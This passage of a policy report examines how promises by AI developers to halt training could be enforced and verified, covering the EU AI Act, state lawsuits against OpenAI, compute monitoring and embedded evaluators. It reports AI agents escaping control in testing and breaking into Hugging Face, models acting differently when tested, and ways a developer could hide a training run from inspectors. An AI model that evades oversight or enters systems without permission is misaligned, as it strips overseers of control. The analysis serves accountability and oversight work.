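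These statutes may also strengthen company law. Delaware courts do not allow directors to knowingly break the law, even for profit. If SB 53 required a company to follow its framework, directors who approved training past the threshold might therefore be personally liable in a shareholders' suit. That risk could worry them more than a $1 million penalty for the company.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks before proceeding, and hold back or withdraw the model as necessary.

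Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. As with the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. But signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so the office can ask why a company moved its threshold.

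The code is voluntary. A signatory that breaks it doesn't automatically break the AI Act, but it loses a simple way of showing that it complies with the Act. The developer in the example would have to convince the Commission that it had reduced the risk in some other way, and its own test results from June would make that difficult.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the report Zvi quotes, so a fine in 2026 could have reached about $138 million. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion,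 because the company's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The Act also allows the Commission to adopt a decision making a developer's commitments legally binding, if the developer offers them to reduce a systemic risk while discussing the problem with the Commission. For example, a developer could offer to stop training until it had passed an agreed test. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer could no longer drop it unilaterally.

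The Commission's power is clearest over models on the European market. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and its list of market measures does not include stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that halting training would reduce the risk, especially for a model the developer intended to sell in Europe. A developer that kept the model for its own use outside Europe would have a good chance of defeating that argument.

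### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

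The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its opening pages that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint concerns promises of careful testing, not a promise to halt, but a court would apply similar reasoning to a developer that promised to stop at a threshold and trained past it.

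OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But it could also count each misleading statement as a violation, which would raise the total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated mostly by counting individual brochures and other marketing messages for its pelvic mesh implants.

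The orders Bonta wants could matter more than the penalties. He is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes will probably include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If OpenAI could not meet such conditions quickly, it might have to stop some training until it did, even without an order to halt.

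The nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises, so if it succeeds, a court could also restrict the dangerous work of a developer that had never published a framework. Bonta would have to show that the potential harm outweighs the social value of the testing, which would be hard for a judge to assess before a disaster. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint in homes, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing.

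In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared "to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found. Bonta also relies partly on incidents the company chose to disclose, and other developers may disclose less if disclosure leads to lawsuits. Bonta replies, in effect, that voluntary disclosure was already failing, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. International Business Times UK reported that no court had yet ruled on either claim.

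### Florida's request for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for more than Bonta has. In June he sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under laws on deception, negligence and public nuisance over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked the judge for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval.

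Uthmeier based part of the motion on OpenAI's statements. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that Altman told the UN Security Council the company "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could control them. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as writing that the defendants had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Altman's statement was too general to be a contract, but a judge could treat it as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

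OpenAI pointed out that it had already paused training its most capable models, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry. It resumed training three days after Uthmeier filed the motion, which illustrates why he wanted a court to decide when the pause should end. The judge had not yet ruled on the motion when FOX 13 covered it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

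Even if Uthmeier wins the halt he asked for, the order may not cover OpenAI's training runs. Tom's Hardware notes that the deception law he relies on allows injunctions that are effective "throughout the state", and OpenAI develops its models elsewhere. A California court would have more power over the company, which is headquartered in San Francisco, but as of early December Bonta had focused on how OpenAI trains and tests its models, and had mainly asked for safer testing rather than a halt.

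The table applies each route to the developer that trained past its threshold in June.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | Remedy | Could it compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Someone who relied on it | Reasonable reliance and a resulting loss | Usually compensation | Very unlikely |
| Signed contract | The other party | A breach of its terms | Damages, cancellation or early repayment; rarely an injunction | **Possibly** |
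| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | California's attorney general | OpenAI defied the agreed safeguards | Court order | **Yes, for a release that the safety committee has stopped** |
| FTC Act | FTC | A misleading statement that matters to consumers, or an unfair practice | Order; penalties for breaking it | **Possibly, for an unfair practice** |
| Securities law | Investors; SEC | An important false or misleading statement; investors also need a loss | Damages or penalties | Very unlikely |
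| Public benefit corporation law | Shareholders with 2% or, if listed, $2 million in shares | Directors failed to balance profit and public purpose | Damages or a court order | Unlikely |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer broke its framework or misstated its compliance | Up to $1 million per violation | **Possibly, combined with the Unfair Competition Law** |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not through its penalties |
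| EU AI Act | European Commission | Failure to reduce systemic risk | Fines of up to 3% of revenue; withdrawal or recall | **Yes, for sales in the EU; uncertain for training** |
| State deception law | State attorneys general; sometimes consumers | A misleading or unfair practice | Injunction, penalties, return of profits | **Possibly; Florida has asked for it** |
| Public nuisance | State attorneys general | Serious harm to the public that outweighs the value of the work | Order to end the nuisance | **Possibly, even without a promise** |

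## How outsiders could check that a developer has stopped

When a developer promises to stop at a danger threshold, outsiders need to check whether its model has reached the threshold and whether the developer has stopped the work it promised to stop. A dishonest developer could report a test score just below the threshold, or announce a halt and keep training. To check the score, outsiders have to test the model, but usually only the developer has it. To check the halt, they have to find out what tens of thousands of chips are doing. Those chips use electricity, fill buildings and need staff, so a large secret training run leaves some traces.

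### Whether the model has reached the threshold

Developers choose, run and interpret most of the tests on their own models. Outsiders usually test a model late in its development and on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR also reported that its result depended heavily on how it treated the model's test runs. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold.

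Testers may not get to examine the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own red-teaming had confirmed the fix, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

Good access doesn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. A model could therefore stay below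 a threshold in the laboratory and exceed it in use.

Some thresholds concern the company as well as the model. To judge whether AI is speeding up its research, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on this risk and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

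The disagreement sharpened in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the estimate with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Her conclusion is disputable because METR's estimate and the policy measure progress differently. Outsiders could not settle the question because Anthropic had removed some key findings from the published report. The company promised its own account of where it stood.

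In September, Elon Musk suggested that rival developers test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A rival would have a stronger reason to look for dangers than a developer testing its own model. But the rival would also have a reason to exaggerate them, and it might learn trade secrets during the tests.

### A training run of 145 days

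Suppose a developer has promised not to carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, five times the size at which a developer can come under California's SB 53. Each of its chips sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run would need

(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds,

which is about 14.5 million chip-days. With 100,000 chips, it would take 145 days.

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a site with 100,000 chips draws about 140 megawatts. That is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images would show the site's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation, and the electricity supplier would know how much power the site used each hour.

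But neither the images nor the power bill would show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. A developer that halts a training run would probably use its 100,000 expensive chips to answer customers' requests rather than leave them idle, especially if it has long cloud contracts that it can't cancel, as Anthropic has. The site would then stay as hot and as busy as before. Serving customers uses power less steadily than training does, because demand rises and falls during the day, but a developer could fill the quiet hours with other work.

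*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, is the most detailed study of the alternatives. It treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because locating a data centre is much easier than learning what it does.

### Checking what the chips computed

Many proposals for closing that gap build on Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In his scheme, software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and rerun short parts of the recorded training to check whether it produces the same weights. A snapshot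 that doesn't match any declared run is evidence that the developer trained a model in secret.

Inspectors need only a small sample because a large run uses many chips. If a secret run occupied 10% of a site's chips, a random check of 30 chips would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one of them. If it occupied 1%, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance.

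Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

1. The developer really did the computing work it declared.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large job.
4. Nobody has a large data centre that inspectors don't know about.

A halt is harder to verify than a safety test because inspectors have to show that something did not happen anywhere. A developer determined to cheat will also look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of secret training runs at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, the developer would build a hidden site and face a 20% risk of being caught.

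For the first three checks, the paper considers three kinds of equipment. One is secure boot, a security feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software can keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret digital key, so that nobody can alter the log unnoticed. Inspectors would learn more from this method than from any other, but they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.

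A related feature, Confidential Computing, could protect trade secrets during an inspection. The developer and the inspector each supply encrypted data to a program that both have examined. The program releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", so the inspector never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The UK institute has tried a version with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into existing versions.

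Inspectors could attach network taps to the cables between chips. During pretraining, chips working on one model must constantly exchange updates, whereas a model serving customers usually runs as many separate copies that don't need to. The taps could detect this difference and check the traffic against what the developer declared. Some taps would work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips.

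The third option is to measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared jobs. Inspectors would rerun samples of those jobs on a separate group of computers that both sides trusted, and add up how much computing the jobs should have taken. If the total fell well short of what the power readings implied, the developer would have to explain the gap. However, these readings are never exact, and an error of 10% at a site with 100,000 chips could hide a job running on 10,000 of them.

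None of this equipment is ready to be used to monitor a halt between determined rivals. According to the paper, rivals could probably circumvent such methods until researchers make substantial progress. Governments that want to use them for an agreement in 2028 would have to pay well beforehand for prototypes and for people to try to defeat them.

### Finding undeclared chips

Chip records are the most direct way to look for a hidden site. A registry would list who owns each advanced chip and where it is, and inspectors could visit a data centre to compare serial numbers with the list. If 20,000 chips had left the factory and appeared at no declared site, inspectors would know to look for them. The method depends on complete sales records. A smuggler or a country with its own chip factories could defeat it, and chips sold before the registry began would be hard to trace.

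Cloud companies could report when a customer rents enough chips for a large training run. They already track how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. But the bill does not show what the customer computed, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to report it. Google is both a cloud company and a developer, so it would be reporting on itself. Baker and colleagues suggest holding cloud companies and governments partly responsible for violations they fail to report, since they should notice them before foreign inspectors do.

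Secret data centres are a bigger concern in an agreement between states than in a promise by one American company. A government can pay for a secret data centre and order its staff to keep quiet. A company like Anthropic would have to hide billions of dollars of spending from its auditors, suppliers and investors, so outsiders mostly need to know what happens inside the data centres they can already find.

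### People who know about the run

The methods closest to being ready depend on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and already well tested in other fields. Such a programme would give staff a confidential way to tell inspectors about a violation without making trade secrets public. How well it works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to their employer.

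Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. Using AI agents for work that once needed a large team would therefore lower a developer's chance of being reported.

Fear would lower those chances further. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California's expert panel wants to extend the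 state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

Inspectors could also interview staff without waiting for someone to come forward, and compare their accounts. Intelligence agencies could gather some of this information without the other country's permission, by recruiting informants or intercepting messages. But a government that relied on secret intelligence might find it hard to convince others that a rival had cheated.

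| Means of checking | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and satellite data | A large site exists and is running | What the site is computing | Available now |
| Chip records | Who should have how many chips | Smuggled, resold and older chips | Sales records exist; a full registry doesn't |
| Cloud companies' reports | Which customers rent enough chips for a large run | The customer's actual work; a developer's own sites | Billing records exist; outsiders need a right to see them |
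| Tamper-evident logs | Which jobs ran on which chips | Unregistered chips, or a hacked log | Security features exist but are not yet strong enough |
| Inspections | Whether the equipment and logs match the declaration | Sites inspectors can't enter, and changes between visits | Possible now with the owner's consent |
| Embedded evaluators | Plans, job records and staff's accounts | Whatever the developer withholds | Pilots under way |
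| Whistleblowers | A deliberate violation and who ordered it | A secret that few people know | Could start quickly |

Evidence from several methods will often be ambiguous, such as power readings that are slightly too high. Baker and colleagues propose a gradual response in which inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips in question. They also warn that strict verification could leak secrets and concentrate power, and recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action.

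### How better methods shrink the run

A prohibited run becomes easier to hide as training methods improve. Suppose that each year a developer needs only a third as many operations to reach the same capability, which is the efficiency gain Anthropic's policy uses in its example of an ordinary year. The table shows how this would change the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations if the chips stayed the same.

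| Years after the promise | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48 days | 33,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 days | 11,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 3,700 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 days | 1,200 |

If efficiency grows threefold a year, then after four years 1,200 chips drawing less than two megawatts could complete the run, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Faster chips would reduce the number further. If AI researchers raised the growth in efficiency to ninefold a year, the run would need only 1,200 chips after two years.

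The margin of error in power readings also becomes more useful over time to a developer that cheats. A training run hidden on 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 chips would take almost four years if it began at the start of the halt, but only about 160 days if it began two years later.

A developer that has promised not to exceed a set number of operations could build the dangerous model in the fourth year without breaking that promise. If it has instead promised not to build a model with a certain capability, the run is still forbidden, but inspectors have to look for a much smaller group of chips. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, and the run in the last row is near the edge of that range.

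They conclude that nobody could prevent such runs indefinitely. Verification could at least give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before the technology spreads. Governments that needed longer could limit chip production or the large experiments through which developers find more efficient methods, but this would be costly.

### Work that continues during a halt on pretraining

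During its pretraining delay, Anthropic can still do reinforcement learning on models that have finished pretraining, run small experiments and use its existing models for research. All three can make its products more capable, or the next pretraining run more productive.

METR's November study shows how much research could continue during a pause in pretraining. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that Anthropic's faster progress did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of AI's share as around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used the models as assistants. Three of the models METR examined had finished training between July and October,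 and the public had not seen them. If a pause in pretraining had begun in November, researchers could still have used all three.

Progress during a pause can also make up for some of the lost time. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by about 14% in six weeks, so a run that starts six weeks late would get as much out of 100,000 chips as the original run would have got from about 114,000. The delayed run would still finish later, but it could produce a better model than the developer had planned.

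Small experiments are almost impossible to monitor from outside because they need so few chips. It may be easier to check whether a company is using a particular model for research. In principle, chip logs or network taps could show which machines hold the model's weights and what those machines do with them. Today, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's job records could check the company's 14-day wait in much the same way.

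The evaluator would still have to judge the purpose of each job. An experiment that teaches a model to notice its own mistakes could make the model both safer and better at research. If the rule exempts safety work, a developer could classify the experiment as safety work in good faith and still speed up development of its next model.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator could inspect those records without waiting for new chips or a treaty. Amodei promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic announced its first detailed arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models'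 architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

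METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

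With this access, METR could probably establish whether Anthropic had postponed its pretraining run. It would need only the schedule, the job records and conversations with the people who manage the chips, not the model's architecture. It would also have to publish quickly, since slow detection makes an agreement easier to break. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, almost twice as long as the minimum delay.

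That study also shows how redactions can make outside findings harder to check. It was separate from the embedding, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

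McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a study of research methods, but a report on a halt shouldn't need to reveal many such secrets. METR could state that no training run above a certain size took place between two dates, without explaining how Anthropic trains its models.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection applies more to a general audit than to the question of whether a developer has stopped, which six people could investigate if they knew where to look.

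### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise to Amodei's in September, including "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms, which differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Length | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
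| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is awaiting agreement | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Not stated | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

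All four assignments are useful, and Zvi considers them good choices. But none involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so none would establish whether it had halted a training run as promised. METR might notice if its chosen run continued, but not if OpenAI started another.

Access to staff is also limited. Apollo can speak to employees OpenAI has approved, but must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no established standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships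 with assessors.

Apollo's rules on publication could limit what it can report during a halt. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had quietly restarted a paused run, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it in some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but it can withhold data because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

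Outside investigators also need enough time, as OpenAI's earlier experience shows. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR and Redwood first had two days at the company and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. A developer that withheld nothing could still overwhelm a small team with more material than it had time to review.

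### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An evaluator with full access may still hesitate to embarrass the company that gave it that access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, so that developers keep working with them.

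An evaluator can feel pressure to soften its findings even if the developer never threatens it. If it accuses the developer of breaking a halt, it might lose the access it needs to study the next model, so it could persuade itself that a milder report would do more good in the long run. A developer can also replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one when the contract ends.

Commercial ties add to the problem. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that developers should not embed anyone who has other significant business with them. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according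 to a report in The Information that Zvi cites.

To reduce auditors' dependence on developers, California's panel suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. A developer could then not punish an auditor for a critical report by choosing a different one next time. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. Companies would apparently still pay for the audits, since the panel wants to add a surcharge to audit fees to fund a public computing project.

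The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. Admitting them would not be enough to make a developer stop. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. They also need a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and rules that require the company to fix what they find.

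Any of these plans would need more evaluators than now exist. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even though it has raised money for them, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Many people with the right skills work for developers, so a state that assigned auditors would at first have to choose among a few small organisations. Several of these already depend on those developers for access.
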